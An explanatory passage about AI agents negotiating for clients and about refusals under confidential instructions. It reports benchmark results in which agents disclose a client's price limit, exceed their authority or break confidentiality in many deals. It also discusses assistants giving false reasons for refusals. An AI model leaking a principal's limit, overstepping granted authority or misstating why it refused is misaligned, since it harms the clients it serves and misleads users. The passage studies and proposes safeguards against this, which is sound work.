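The price fell by $60 and then by $36. Under this rule, each drop is 1 − *k* times the previous one, so 1 − *k* = 0.6 and *k* = 0.4. The first drop was therefore 40% of the original gap, which must have been $150. The limit is $450, although the agent never mentioned it. The other side can work this out only if it guesses the form of the rule correctly, as with the two modified offers that revealed the toy rule.

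The agent could instead lower its price by $20 a round regardless of the limit. Until it stopped, its offers would reveal only that it had not yet reached the limit. If the agent would have accepted any offer within its limit, a final refusal always reveals that the refused offer was outside it.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often agents disclose a client's limit in words. The benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios, including refund disputes, medical bills and second-hand sales. The agent acts for a simulated client who sets a limit and may require approval for some steps. The other party follows a fixed program, so every agent faces the same opponent. If the agent states the limit, the opponent offers exactly that and won't improve on it.

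Among 17 open-weight models, the share of negotiations in which the agent disclosed its instructed price limit ranged from 2% to 80%. With all but one model, agents disclosed the limit more often than they accepted a deal worse than the limit. In one exchange, an agent asked for a $165 credit, added that its client would file a complaint unless the two sides agreed on at least $145, and got $145.

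Liu also calculated how much disclosing the client's limit worsens the outcome. On a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best achievable deal, a careful rule-based agent averaged 0.70, but it averaged 0 when a sentence stating the limit was added. For two language models, forcing the same disclosure lowered the score by about 0.3 in negotiations that ended in a deal with or without it and where the agent had not already revealed the limit.

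The models also failed in ways other than disclosure. Across all models, 48% of agreements involved at least one breach of the client's limit, authority or confidentiality, so a high rate of deals is poor evidence that an agent serves its client. The best model got the right outcome without a breach in 75% of scenarios and the worst in 6%, compared with 92% for the rule-based agent.

These figures may overstate the financial harm, because the simulated opponent exploits every disclosure and current language models often don't. But the benchmark doesn't count leaks through the pattern of offers. Liu tested no models above 120 billion parameters and turned extended reasoning off or kept it low, so the strongest commercial models might do better.

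An explicit rule helps only with the behaviour it controls. In a test on one model, a program that blocked unauthorised agreements prevented nearly all of them, but it didn't prevent disclosures because it didn't read the messages. Keeping the limit out of the model's instructions would be safer. A separate program could hold the limit and accept or refuse each offer, so the model would have no number to reveal.

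### Refusals under confidential instructions

Developers publish some of the rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave, including how to treat instructions from businesses that build on them. These businesses add their own instructions, which are often confidential. Readers of the published rules can learn what kinds of refusal to expect, but often can't tell whether a particular refusal came from those rules, the business's instructions or the model's training.

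Suppose a travel company privately instructs its assistant to approve refunds of up to $200 and leave larger ones to a manager. A customer asks for $300. The assistant could give any of these replies:

| Reply | True? | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| It can't approve the refund | Yes | Only the outcome |
| It has instructions that prevent this and can't share them | Yes | That a confidential rule exists |
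| It can't approve the refund, but a manager can review it | Yes | A way forward, but not the threshold |
| It could approve $200 | Yes | An amount that passes, and probably the threshold |
| A refund would be unfair to other customers | No | A false reason |

The reply about the manager is the most useful one that keeps the threshold private. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should at least tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can seek help elsewhere. Giving the false reason is worse than saying nothing, because the customer may argue about fairness instead of asking for a manager.

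A model might unintentionally give a false reason for a refusal, since it can't reliably identify the cause. Even "my instructions don't allow this" could be wrong if the model would have refused anyway because of its training. The company can check by removing the instruction and running the same request several times. An auditor with confidential access could repeat the test if the company had kept the exact instructions, model version and settings. Any cryptographic commitment would have to cover all three.

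Hiding an instruction from the user doesn't cancel a legal duty to explain. If a US lender confidentially instructed a model to refuse applicants with a past bankruptcy, and the model left the bankruptcy out of the rejection notice, the lender would be responsible for the omission.
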